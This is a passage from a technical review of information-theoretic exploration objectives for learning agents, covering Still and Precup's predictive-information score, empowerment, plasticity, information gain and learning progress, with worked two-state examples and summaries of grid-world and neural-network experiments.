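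The calculation also takes P(h), the frequency of each history, as given, but an agent that changes its policy will soon have different histories. If O covers more than the next observation, P(o|h,a) changes as well, because it depends on what the agent does later. Marzen objects that Still's derivation accounts for the policy's effect on only one step, although the policy affects all future observations.

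Marzen's own method maximises task reward instead of the score, with penalties for memory of the past and for how much the action depends on the internal state. It recalculates the statistics of the world's states after every change of policy. This only partly fixes the problem, because the formula for each new policy still treats those statistics as constants.

Marzen also argues that the method converges roughly to the global optimum, but this claim seems too strong. Suppose an agent stores nothing in its internal state and its actions ignore that state. Changing only one of these brings no benefit, so Marzen's updates leave the agent as it is, even if storing information and acting on it would earn more reward. The method is also very demanding, even for simple, partially observed worlds. For a worked example, Marzen used a linear world with Gaussian noise and maximised the objective numerically.

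### More data, more detail

So far, we have assumed that the agent knows the true probabilities. A real agent has to estimate them from its own record, and if λ is too low for the amount of data, it creates states for patterns that occurred by chance, as a passive learner does.

Still and Bialek, in *How many clusters?*, calculated the size of this error for a passive data set. When each data point belongs to exactly one cluster, N observations exaggerate the information by about

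(number of clusters × number of possible outcomes) / (2N ln 2) bits.

With ten possible outcomes, each extra cluster adds about 0.07 bits of spurious information when there are 100 observations and 0.0007 bits when there are 10,000. A new cluster is worthwhile only if it increases the measured information by more than this. The calculation assumes enough data for the estimated probabilities to be close to the true ones.

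Based on this result, Still proposes a schedule in which a learning agent sets λ and μ at each time step to the lowest values that are safe for the amount of data it has collected. As the agent collects more data, both values fall, so its model becomes more detailed and its actions respond more specifically to its history. The earlier work with Bialek provides a bound for λ, but Still left the bound for μ to be worked out. With actions, the agent must estimate a separate prediction for each pair of state and action, so it presumably needs more data for the same level of detail.

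This correction keeps the agent from seeing patterns that aren't there, but it does not make the agent collect the data it lacks. *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* (2011) uses a different objective to do that. Its agent chooses actions using their expected information gain, which it calculates from the data it already has. It cannot calculate how much an action would actually teach it, because that depends on the true probabilities and on a result it has not yet seen.

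### Adding a task reward

Still and Precup combine the score with a task reward. In their fully observed worlds the agent needs no summary of history, so the cost of the model disappears. With s′ for the next state, the objective becomes

I(S,A;S′) + αV − μ I(S;A),

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less, and α sets how much the agent cares about reward. For a robot whose reward is energy, α could depend on the charge of its battery, so that a "hungry" robot explores less.

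To derive the policy, Still and Precup suppose that the agent follows its current policy at every time step except one, where it may act differently. The frequencies of the states at that step are then fixed, and the best way to act is

P(a|s) = P(a) exp{[D(p(s′|s,a) || p(s′)) + αQ(s,a)]/μ} / Z(s).

Here Q(s,a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The divergence is the exploration term from before, and it adds a bonus for actions that lead to unusual states. The control term is absent because the agent sees the state directly.

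Suppose a robot must choose between a corridor, where it spends half its time, and a side room, where it spends one sixteenth. Both moves are certain to succeed. The bonus is 1 bit for the corridor and 4 bits for the side room, and the corridor's Q is higher by 4. At low μ, the robot enters the side room if α is below 0.75. If these visits raise the side room's share of the robot's time to a quarter while the corridor's stays at a half, the side room's bonus falls to 2 bits, and the robot prefers it only if α is below 0.25.

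Without the score in the objective, the bonus, which is the only source of curiosity, disappears. The policy is then Boltzmann exploration with an extra factor P(a), which discourages actions that the agent rarely uses. Still and Precup thus give random exploration an unusual justification: it is the best way to earn reward with a simple policy, which needs less memory.

Their algorithm repeats the following steps while the agent acts:

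1. Update the estimate of how often each state occurs.
2. Starting from the previous policy, recalculate P(a), p(s′) and the policy until the policy stops changing.
3. Take an action from this policy, and observe the reward and the next state.
4. Update Q, either exactly or with a standard learning rule.

If the agent does not know how its world works, it can estimate p(s′|s,a) from its observations and use the estimate in the same formulas. The parameter μ can stay fixed, fall as the agent gains experience, or fall to near zero within each time step, which gives a deterministic policy.

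Still and Precup guarantee only a local optimum, and only if the agent calculates everything exactly from the true probabilities. They left convergence from samples as an open problem. In one of their two-state worlds, treating the state frequencies as fixed leads to a different policy from the one that scores highest in the long run.

### Looking more than one step ahead

In Still and Precup's bonus, Q includes rewards far in the future, but the divergence covers only the next state. The bonus therefore gives an agent no incentive to cross two familiar rooms to reach an interesting one. In Still's original version, a single action can be a sequence of movements, but the agent can't react to anything it sees along the way. Still describes planning successive actions as a desirable extension.

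*Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) later extended the penalty on policy memory to many steps, penalizing the agent at each one for departing from a default policy. The best default is the agent's average behaviour, weighted by how often it visits each state under its policy. These frequencies therefore depend on the policy and are no longer fixed in advance.

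Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a similar penalty from the reward at each step, so the agent's learned values include the memory penalties for later actions. They tested this in two small grid worlds, one with holes in the ice and one with a cliff. Increasing the weight on the penalty produced simpler policies that earned less reward, although the agents still acted precisely near the holes and along the cliff. When the map changed, heavily penalised agents lost less reward at first but earned less in the end. Both papers maximise task reward and leave out the predictive score.

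The same method can't be applied directly to the score, because the exploration bonus depends on p(s′), which changes with the policy, whereas the task reward for a given state and action stays the same whatever the agent does elsewhere.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes an agent that uses predictive information to plan ahead and learns the probabilities as it goes. The agent uses a Bayesian model of its world to evaluate whole sequences of future actions, then takes the first action of the best sequence. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the length of the plan, so plans have to be short.

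This method lifts two of Still's restrictions, but its measure uses only sensor readings. It is the mutual information between the first and second halves of the readings that the agent expects from a plan, calculated separately for each fixed sequence of actions. If the agent knows that the lamp is on and that the push-button works, it can predict every reading that any plan would produce. Every plan then scores zero because there is no uncertainty left to remove, whereas Still's measure gives the same lamp a full bit when the agent decides by coin toss whether to press.

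## Exact calculations in small worlds: what the objective rewards

An agent with a working push-button lamp scores 1 bit per step whether it presses the button every time or tosses a coin to decide, so you can't tell much about what the agent is doing from its total score alone. In worlds with only two states, you can work out the best policy, its score and where each part of that score comes from in a few lines of algebra.

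### What the state tells and what the action adds

The chain rule for mutual information splits the score into the state's share, I(S;O), and the action's share, I(A;O|S):

I(S,A;O) = [H(O) − H(O|S)] + [H(O|S) − H(O|S,A)] = I(S;O) + I(A;O|S).

Suppose the agent presses the button at random, one time in ten. A forecaster who sees the lamp can guess that it will stay as it is, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the state's share is 0.53 bits. Knowing the action removes the remaining 0.47 bits, which are the action's share. Pressing more or less often changes the two shares, but their total stays at 1 bit.

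The action's share cannot exceed H(A|S), the uncertainty about the action given the state. This share is therefore zero for an agent that always takes the same action in the same state, however powerful its actions are.

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A;O|S=s) over all ways of choosing the action in a state s, so it does not depend on the agent's habits in this way. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 for a sequence of n actions and the observation that follows. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) proves that in a deterministic world it equals log₂ of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent beside a working lamp switch has an empowerment of 1 bit even if it never touches the switch.

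The agent need not choose its actions in the way that attains the maximum. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) calls this maximizing choice "a device for scoring the state". Empowerment thus measures what an agent could do from its current state, whereas the action's share measures what it does. The action's share is never larger than empowerment when both are averaged over the states the agent visits. Empowerment also leaves out the state's share, so an agent that only watches a regular world has no empowerment.

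### Which way the influence runs

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot distinguish an agent that controls a lamp from one that responds to it. Suppose one agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press a lamp's working push-button. Another agent's lamp flickers at random because of a loose wire, and the agent presses the button whenever it has just seen the lamp on. Over a long run, the mutual information between each agent's actions and observations is about 1 bit per step.

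Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two cases. From actions to observations, it is

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summed over the steps i.

Each term measures how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the newest observation once all the earlier observations are known. The agent with the working button has 1 bit per step in this direction and none in the other, while the agent with the loose wire has the reverse. The information in the two directions always adds up to the mutual information between the full sequences of actions and observations.

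*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses the information from observations to actions to define an agent's plasticity, or how much its experience influences its behaviour. If agent and environment swap roles, the agent's plasticity becomes the environment's empowerment. The paper also proves an upper limit on the sum of an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretch of time. With two actions and two observations, the limit is about 1 bit per step, so an agent that uses a full bit per step to steer the lamp has no information left for reacting to it.

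In a fully observed world, if the agent's policy depends only on the present state, the directed information from actions to observations equals the action's share of the score at each step and excludes the state's share. When the agent presses every time, its actions never vary, so the directed information is zero in both directions, yet the score is 1 bit. The objective therefore also rewards regularities that do not come from the agent's moment-to-moment choices.

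Abel and colleagues illustrate their trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. A coin toss controls the light in the leftmost room, the lever controls it in the rightmost room, and the rooms between them mix the two. Plasticity is highest on the left and empowerment is highest on the right. If the coin is fair, the predictive score is zero on the left and can reach 1 bit on the right, so, like empowerment, it is higher on the right. But if the coin's bias drifts over time, a mouse that stays on the right never observes the change.

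### A dial with two useful settings

Still and Precup worked out two examples with no task reward. The first has two states, and the agent chooses the probability a, anywhere from 0 to 1, that the state changes. At a = 0 the state stays the same, at a = 1 it always switches, and at a = 1/2 it is equally likely to do either.

Write h(a) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The score is then

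I(S,A;S') = H(S') − the average of h(a).

A setting of 0.1 leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and only the settings 0 and 1 leave none. If the agent uses only those two, the dial works like the lamp's push-button, and choosing between them with a fair coin scores 1 bit, the most that two states allow. Still and Precup call this the "clever random" policy because the agent chooses at random, but only among actions whose results are certain.

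As with the lamp, always switching does equally well in the long run. Tossing a biased coin does too, provided that the agent uses the same coin in both states and sometimes switches. Still and Precup also count "always stay" among the best policies. This is correct for an average over many agents, half of which started in each state, but a single agent that never leaves its state has no uncertainty to reduce and scores zero.

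To single out the fair coin, Still and Precup add a self-consistency condition, which requires the best policy to reproduce itself when the agent puts it into the policy formula. When the states are equally common, staying and switching get the same exploration bonus, so they tie. Still and Precup give tied actions equal probability, so one update turns any of the winning policies into the fair coin.

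But the formula does not make tied actions equally likely, because it also multiplies by each action's overall frequency, P(a). It therefore returns "always switch" and a biased coin unchanged too. The penalty on policy memory is zero for all these policies, so it does not break the tie either. The tie-breaking rule, not the objective, therefore selects the exploring policy.

Still and Precup's appendix also contains a better argument for the fair coin. Suppose the agent is in state 0 with probability 0.9. Always switching makes the next state 1 with the same probability, so that step scores 0.47 bits. Tossing a fair coin makes both next states equally likely whatever the current probabilities are, so it scores the full bit. Only the fair coin is therefore best for every distribution over the current state.

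### One reliable state and one unreliable state

The second world has two actions, "stay" and "flip". In the reliable state, "stay" keeps the agent there and "flip" moves it to the unreliable state. In the unreliable state, either action leads to either state with equal probability. Still and Precup use this world to test their objective. They write that the objective would be wrong if the best policy were to stay in the reliable state forever, because the agent would leave part of the world unexplored.

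Let q be the probability that the agent stays when it is in the reliable state, and p the fraction of time it spends there in the long run. The agent arrives in the reliable state either by staying or by a lucky toss in the unreliable one, so

p = pq + (1 − p)/2, which gives p = 1/(3 − 2q).

Only the unreliable state leaves any uncertainty once state and action are known, and it leaves 1 bit. The long-run score is therefore

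I(S,A;S') = h(p) − (1 − p).

The score's slope, log₂[(1 − p)/p] + 1, is zero when p is twice 1 − p, so the agent does best to spend 2/3 of its time in the reliable state. This requires staying there with probability 3/4. The maximum score is h(2/3) − 1/3 = log₂ 3 − 1, or about 0.585 bits.

The appendix prints log₂ 3 − 1/3, about 5/4 bits, for the same policy. This must be an error, because a two-valued outcome has at most 1 bit of entropy. The formula just before it is correct and gives 0.585 bits, so a term of 2/3 seems to be missing from the last step.

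These are the long-run values for several policies, in bits except for the first two columns:

| Probability of staying, q | Share of time in reliable state, p | H(S') | Left over once S and A are known | Score | State's share, I(S;S') | Action's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
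| 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the best policy, nearly all of the score comes from the agent's choice in the reliable state, which adds 2/3 × h(3/4) = 0.54 bits. The state by itself contributes 0.04 bits.

The objective passes Still and Precup's test, since the best agent keeps trying both actions in the reliable state. That agent also spends a third of its time in the unreliable state, where it can't predict anything. The unreliable state is the only alternative to the reliable one, so without visits to it the agent's future would have no variety. When the agent chooses to enter the unreliable state, it knows it will get there, but it then has to go through steps it can't predict.

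Still and Precup say that the agent starts with q = 1/2 and finds 3/4 asymptotically, but their policy formula does not lead there. The formula treats the current state frequencies as fixed. This also fixes the remaining uncertainty, so the agent can raise its score only by raising H(S'). H(S') is highest when the next state is a fair coin toss, which requires q = 1/2 whatever the frequencies are. The agent therefore stays at 1/2 and scores 0.50 bits. If it started at 3/4 instead, the formula would give leaving a bonus of 1.58 bits and staying only 0.58, which would push the agent to leave more often. The bonus doesn't account for the unpredictable steps that follow each departure, two on average, before the agent gets back.

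### The same world with the action left out

The sensor-only measure, I(S;S'), is the state's share alone. For this world it is

I(S;S') = h(p) − p h(q) − (1 − p).

The measure is highest when the agent always leaves the reliable state. Then p is 1/3, and the measure is h(1/3) − 0 − 2/3 = 0.25 bits. There is a second, lower peak of 0.09 bits where the agent stays about 92% of the time. Still and Precup write that maximising the measure makes the agent always stay in the reliable state, but in the long run that policy has p = 1 and the measure is zero, its lowest possible value.

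The claim is partly right for a single step. If the agent is equally likely to be in either state now, always staying gives the next state probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and always leaving reverses them. Both policies score h(3/4) − 1/2 = 0.31 bits, the maximum for that step. But if the agent keeps staying, it soon has nothing left to predict.

The correction reverses the policy, but Still and Precup's wider point remains true. An agent that maximises the sensor-only measure never tries staying in the reliable state, so it too leaves part of the world unexplored. This is relevant to most of the robot experiments, which use the sensor-only measure.

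### The same world scored by empowerment

One-step empowerment is 1 bit in the reliable state and zero in the unreliable one. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* describes empowerment maximisation in a deterministic world as heading for the state from which the agent can reach the most future states. Here, the same principle leads the agent to the reliable state and keeps it there. The agent could leave but never does, so its predictive score is zero.

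A longer horizon doesn't change this preference, although the measured influence depends on what one counts. From the unreliable state, two actions give the agent 0.19 bits of influence over where it ends up, because the second action matters only if the first step happened to lead to the reliable state. Counting the observation in between as well raises this to 0.50 bits, because that observation shows whether the second action had any effect. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* uses this fuller version, based on directed information, and notes that it is never smaller than the original. From the reliable state, the fuller version gives log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, so the agent still stays there.

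An agent that maximises its actual influence, p h(q), stays with a probability of about 0.68 and gets 0.55 bits from its actions. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, searched the policies of what appears to be the same world with the labels changed, and report a probability of 2/3. This is close to the 3/4 that maximises the full score, because the state's share of the score is so small here. The policy that maximises plasticity leaves the reliable state every time, because only the unreliable state produces observations that the agent can't foresee and can therefore react to.

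### Noise, a blank wall, a clock and an echo

Four simpler scenes isolate the two shares of the score. In each, the agent already knows how the scene works and predicts only the next observation.

- **Noise:** a broken clock jumps at random among 12 equally likely readings.
- **Constant scene:** the agent faces a blank wall.
- **Clock:** a working clock moves on one hour between observations. All 12 readings are equally common, and each determines the next.
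- **Echo:** the agent says one of 8 words at random and hears itself.

All values are in bits, and the last column subtracts the smallest amount of memory that achieves the full score. As before, λ is the weight of the penalty on the model's memory, and μ is the weight of the penalty on the policy's memory.

| Scene | H(O) | Left over once S and A are known | Score | State's share | Action's share | Score minus memory penalties |
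|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant scene | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 3.58 | 0 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 0 | 3.58(1 − λ) |
| Echo | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The clock and the echo both score far higher than the best policies in the two-state worlds, although the agent has nothing left to learn from either. The clock has zero empowerment and the echo has 3 bits, so an agent that maximises empowerment would ignore the clock but not the echo.

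Still's memory penalties discourage the agent from predicting the clock but not from producing the echo. To predict the clock, the agent has to keep the current reading in its internal state, which incurs a penalty of 3.58λ. Once λ exceeds 1, this penalty is larger than the predictive information gained. The echo requires no memory, and neither does the rocker switch when its side is chosen by a coin toss. The agent predicts the echo from the word it is about to say, and it picks that word without regard to the past. It therefore keeps all 3 bits of predictive information however high λ and μ are.

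The penalties favour babble over orderly speech. If the agent recites its 8 words in a fixed order, each word depends on the one before, so the policy needs 3 bits of memory and the value falls to 3(1 − μ). The penalties also favour babble over the push-button lamp, which is worth 1 − λ. As the penalty on memory rises, an agent that can attend to only the lamp or the echo has more reason to choose the echo. A larger vocabulary would also make the echo more valuable, with 1,024 words worth 10 bits.

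If the agent can talk and work the lamp at the same time, and the two don't affect each other, its total score is the sum of the two scores, so it has no reason to give up either activity. The echo becomes a distraction when the agent's time, attention or senses are limited.

### Is the echo a fair objection?

The objective does not reward pure noise. In another of Lucas and Precup's worlds, an agent has to choose between a room where every action leads to a random cell and a room where it can move freely. An agent that maximises plasticity chooses the random room. The predictive score would be zero there, whereas in the other room it can be as high as log₂ of the number of cells. A high-scoring life can still include noise if noise is the only source of variety, as in the unreliable state.

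The clock represents a broader problem, because much of what a camera sees is predictable but irrelevant. Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, trained simulated robots in front of moving video backgrounds. Their method gives priority to the action's share, which they write as

I(A;Z'|Z) = H(A|Z) − H(A|Z,Z'),

where Z and Z' are the network's successive descriptions of the scene. The first term favours varied actions, and the second favours descriptions from which one can work out what the action was. A background video reveals nothing about the robot's action, so it earns no credit. Combined with a task reward, the method earned up to 20% more reward than the best existing methods after a million steps.

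This is good evidence that the action's share helps against distractions the agent doesn't cause. It doesn't help against the echo, whose whole score comes from that share. Random speech makes the actions as varied as possible, and the sound reveals exactly which word the agent chose.

Csaky raises this problem for empowerment, and the same argument applies to the predictive score. He calls such a signal a settable distractor. In his example, a robot may control a light switch while remaining uncertain about the state of a hidden latch. He proves that an agent can have any number of bits of empowerment while its observations carry no information about the hidden state of the world. He proposes counting a controllable signal only if changing it would improve later evidence about a chosen target or affect the task reward. That excludes the echo, but someone has to choose the target, so the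 objective no longer comes from the agent's own signals alone.

Csaky also treats the agent's private random choices as known when measuring what it has discovered, so they don't count as discoveries. The echo then provides zero bits, because the chosen word determines the sound. But this correction also isn't enough by itself, because his hidden state of the world includes the random events that produce noise. The broken clock would therefore count as a source of discoveries unless the target excludes those events.

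Another remedy is to reward improvement in prediction instead of predictability. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) adopts this idea from Jürgen Schmidhuber. The reward is the prediction loss of the agent's earlier model minus that of its updated model, on the same recent observations. The blank wall yields no reward once the agent expects it, and noise yields none once the agent has learned its frequencies. The clock and the echo yield reward only while the agent is learning how they work, so an agent that has learned all four scenes gets no reward from any of them.

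One can also argue for keeping the score as it is. Still and Precup want the agent to produce data from which it can learn about varied situations and ways of behaving, and random speech provides examples of every word. *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops* compares Still's objective to play. Children often inspect a new object until they understand it, then play with it to keep the stimulation changing. The paper suggests that information gain may correspond to inspection and predictive information to play. It proposes adding the two objectives, so that an agent would investigate first and play later.

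The sum should help early on, when the agent has much to learn and its predictions are still poor. But information gain falls to zero as the agent's model becomes accurate, while the echo still adds 3 bits at every step. The objective would therefore keep rewarding the agent for talking to itself even after it has learned everything about its voice.

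## Does a higher value mean that more has been learned?

A high score doesn't show that the agent is learning anything. An agent that knows its own voice perfectly still scores 3 bits for every random word it hears itself say. The definition of I(S,A;O) uses the true probabilities, so the score measures how much someone who knew them could predict from the state and action. The agent itself may not be able to.

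### Information available and information captured

Suppose the agent predicts with a model q(o|s,a), which may differ from the true probabilities p(o|s,a). Its average log-loss has two parts:

average log-loss = H(O|S,A) + the average of D(p||q).

The first part is uncertainty that no model can remove, and the second is the extra loss from the model's errors. Subtracting both sides from H(O) gives

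H(O) − average log-loss = I(S,A;O) − the average of D(p||q).

The left side is the information the model captures. It cannot exceed I(S,A;O), the information available in the world, because D(p||q) is never negative. The two are equal only if the model is right about everything that happens under the agent's policy.

For the lamp with a working push-button, the available information is 1 bit if the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button. An agent that gives each correct result a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so it captures 0.85 bits. One that always predicts 50:50 captures nothing. One that gives the correct results a probability of only 0.1 captures −2.32 bits, so it would do better to ignore its model and guess from the overall frequencies.

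If the policy and the state summary stay fixed, H(O) and I(S,A;O) are constants. The agent can then capture more information only by lowering its log-loss, which is ordinary maximum likelihood training, so every increase is learning. If the agent also improves its state summary, for example by starting to remember whether the lamp was on, the available information can rise too, and that increase is also learning.

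Once the policy can change, the captured information can rise without any learning. If an agent can already predict how each of its words will sound, choosing at random among 8 words instead of 2 raises the value from 1 bit to 3. The captured information can also fall while the agent learns. If the agent stops talking to investigate an unfamiliar switch, it loses the 3 bits per step that it got from talking, and it can't yet predict what the switch will do.

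Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, use the same bound and explain why H(O) matters. When a model learns from a fixed data set, H(O) is constant and can be ignored in training. When an agent chooses its data, H(O) depends on the agent's actions. An agent that only minimised its log-loss could do so perfectly by facing a blank wall. H(O) is hard to estimate for camera images, which is one reason to use the contrastive bounds common in neural-network training.

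### A switch that copies or inverts

Consider a switch with two positions, 0 and 1, and a light that shows 0 or 1. The switch either always copies its position to the light or always inverts it, and the agent considers the two rules equally likely. It tosses a fair coin to choose each position. These are the values in bits:

| Trial | Available information | Captured by the agent | Score computed from the agent's beliefs | Information gain about the rule |
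|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Every later one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Before the first trial, the agent expects 0 and 1 with equal probability whatever it does, so under its beliefs, its action gives no information about the result. The first result reveals the rule, and the agent gains 1 bit of information. From then on it can predict every result and has nothing left to learn. The score computed from its beliefs is now the entropy of its action, which is 1 bit if it chooses its position by coin toss and zero if it always chooses the same position.

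In both rows, the captured information and the information gain add up to the available information. This holds more generally, on average, if the agent predicts by averaging over all the rules it considers possible and its probabilities for those rules are right. The expected information gain from the next result then equals the expected value of D(p||q), an identity that *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter) also uses. So the information such an agent can expect to gain from a result equals the predictive information it doesn't yet capture. This uncaptured information is the excess loss on a learning curve, except that the agent's actions affect how fast it falls.

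The difference between the last two columns affects what an agent does. Suppose at each step it can use either the untested switch or the lamp with the faulty button. It already understands the lamp, which is worth 0.53 bits per step. A short-sighted agent that maximises the score computed from its beliefs gives the switch 0 and the lamp 0.53, so it chooses the lamp. It makes the same comparison at every later step, so it never finds out how the switch works.

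An agent that plans further ahead can do better. Over two steps, the switch is worth 0 + 1 = 1 bit and the lamp 1.06 bits, but over three steps the switch is worth 2 bits and the lamp 1.59. The agent will see this only if its plan accounts for what it will learn from the first trial. If it holds its current beliefs fixed while planning, it will value the switch at 0 bits at every step.

Even a far-sighted agent learns only what raises its score. Suppose a second, untested switch controls the same light. An agent that has learned how the first switch works already scores 1 bit, the maximum for a light with two values, so it has no reason to test the second. An agent that maximises information gain would test each switch once and then have no reason to test either again.

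The abstract of Still and Precup's paper describes exploration as behaviour that "optimizes information gain". This is correct if the phrase means predictive information, but not if it means learning which hypothesis is true. In an unknown world, the agent has to compute its exploration bonus from an estimated model, so the bonus depends on how that model treats rare actions. If the model predicts all states equally for an untried action, and the agent has visited all states equally often, the bonus for that action is zero. If the model copies observed frequencies, the bonus can be too high. After one look at the broken clock with 12 random readings, the agent would treat the reading it saw as certain and compute a bonus of 3.58 bits, although the true bonus is zero. This false bonus shrinks with more looks, so it may encourage some useful exploration by accident.

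### Rewarding the learning itself

Information gain is older than any of these agents. Paninski traces the idea of using it to choose experiments to work by Lindley in 1956. The experimenter picks the input whose response is expected to say the most about the unknown parameters, given the data so far:

expected information gain = H(θ) − the expected H(θ) after the result,

where θ is whatever the experimenter wants to know. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, derives three criteria for choosing data, which differ in what the learner wants information about. All three assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, and he suggests that this may be their main weakness. The switch illustrates the problem. If it in fact alternates between copying and inverting, an agent that considers only the two fixed rules expects to learn nothing after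 the first trial. It has no reason to carry out the second trial, which would show that it is wrong.

Learning progress is the fall in prediction loss from an agent's old model to its updated one, and measuring it does not require a list of hypotheses. Because both models are scored on the same observations, H(O) cancels, and an agent can't raise this reward merely by choosing more varied experience. On the first trial of the switch, the loss falls from 1 bit to 0, which leaves no further progress to make. Schmidhuber proposed such rewards in 1991, and Oudeyer and Kaplan, among others, have argued that a robot could develop on its own by seeking patterns that are both new and learnable.

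Measured progress depends on the choice of test observations. A neural network that memorises one reading of the broken clock can cut its loss on that reading from 3.58 bits to almost nothing while getting worse at predicting the next one. Testing on fresh observations avoids this but gives a noisier measurement, because the difference between two successive models is usually small.

Knowledge-seeking agents take information gain to its theoretical limit. They consider a very large set of possible worlds, in some versions every world a computer could simulate, and plan far ahead to find out which one they are in. Orseau's first versions, from 2011, sought observations they considered improbable. This works in a deterministic world because an agent can be unsure of a result only if it is unsure which world it is in. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015)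 reports that an agent of this type eventually behaves optimally, by its own standard, in every deterministic computable world.

In a noisy world, the entropy of an agent's prediction is not a reliable measure of how much the agent will learn. According to Aslanides and colleagues, an observation can be unpredictable because the agent is uncertain about the world or because the world itself is random. The entropy is the expected information gain plus the average noise. For the untested switch this is 1 + 0 bits, and for a clot that the agent already knows to be random it is 0 + 3.58 bits. An agent that maximises the total will watch the clock forever. In a 2013 interview with MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau gave the example of an agent staring at a detuned television.

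Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore reward the agent only for information gain, measured as the fall in the entropy of its beliefs. They prove that this agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it could not escape. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which does not raise Still's score.

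These agents are idealized and impractical to build as defined. Aslanides and colleagues built approximate versions for small grid worlds, but had to limit what the agents could be uncertain about, for example to the location of a reward. Even a 6 × 6 grid with two types of tile has 2³⁶, or about 70 billion, possible layouts, which is too many to list in memory.

### Exploration objectives compared in small worlds

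In *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, Little and Sommer tested how quickly different objectives lead to an accurate model. They measured an agent's ignorance by its missing information, the sum of D(p||q) over every pair of state and action. The log-loss bound contains the same divergences, but missing information weights every pair equally, including pairs that the agent rarely meets.

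Their agents could see the state of the world but had to learn where each action led. There were 200 worlds of each of three types:

- **Dense Worlds** had 10 states and 4 actions, with all the transition probabilities drawn at random.
- **Mazes** had 36 rooms and 4 unreliable movements, plus 30 hidden transporters that sent the agent to a single room that was hard to leave.
- **1-2-3 Worlds** had 10 states and 3 actions. The first action led to one certain state, the second to either of two states, and the third to any of three.

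For each possible result of an action, the main agent calculated how much its model would change, then averaged these changes. Little and Sommer call this average the predicted information gain. One version considered only the next action, and another planned about ten steps ahead. For comparison, they included an agent that acted at random and one that could jump to any state before each action.

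In Dense Worlds, acting at random was almost as good as jumping. Considering only the next action helped in 1-2-3 Worlds but was no better than random action in mazes, where the most informative rooms could be many steps away. Planning ahead helped most in mazes and moderately in 1-2-3 Worlds. An agent that planned with the true map of the maze did only slightly better than one that planned with its own imperfect model.

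The planning agent also learned faster in mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds than agents using older methods. Choosing the least-used action in each state was no better than random action. Seeking out rarely visited states helped in mazes but was worse than random action in the other worlds. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) had reported that an agent rewarded for past changes in its model could explore some noisy worlds much faster than a random agent. In Little and Sommer's worlds, this method generally did worse than random action because it started slowly and caught up only later.

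Little and Sommer then stopped the agents at various points and used each agent's model to plan routes and collect rewards. Only the agent that planned for information gain was always among the best at both tasks. It even did better than an agent that had practised by setting itself destinations.

This is good evidence that planning for information gain produces useful models in small worlds. But the test favoured this approach, because the agents knew the exact distribution the experimenters had drawn the worlds from. The choice of objective may also matter less than the planning, since two other measures of expected change in the model also beat random action in mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds when the agent planned ahead. Still and Precup reach the same conclusion from an unpublished 2010 report by Little and Sommer.

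Little and Sommer argue that maximising predictive information does not by itself lead to fast learning, but the comparison did not include predictive information, so this has not been shown experimentally. The argument seems plausible in their 1-2-3 Worlds, where an agent can learn where the first action leads in one try but needs several tries for the third. An agent that maximises predictive information has a reason to favour the first action, which leaves no uncertainty, over the third, which leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty even when the agent understands it.

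### Searching for hidden objects

Azar, Piot and colleagues (2019), in *World Discovery Models*, trained neural networks to explore worlds that they could see only in part. Their agent, NDIGO, predicts what it will observe a few steps later, once with its latest observation and once without. The reward is the difference in loss:

reward = loss without the latest observation − loss with it.

In front of a television showing static, both losses are large but nearly equal, so the reward is close to zero.

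In the first experiment, the agent started in the central room of five and could see only the 5 × 5 cells around it. One room contained an object that stayed still but had a new position in each episode. Another contained an object that jumped to a random cell at every step. An episode lasted 400 steps, and these are the average numbers of steps for which trained agents had each object in view:

| Agent's reward | Still object | Randomly jumping object |
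|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 14 | 25 |
| Prediction error | 0.1 | 158 |
| Learning progress | 27 | 23 |
| Prediction error in learned features (ICM) | 145 | 24 |
| NDIGO, predicting 1 step ahead | 121 | 19 |
| NDIGO, predicting 4 steps ahead | 300 | 1 |

Azar and colleagues measured learning separately from the reward by training another network to estimate the objects' true positions from the agent's internal state, without letting this training affect the agent. For the still object, the four-step NDIGO agent had less than a tenth of the loss of the next best method. Other NDIGO agents could track a bouncing object with small errors after it had left their view.

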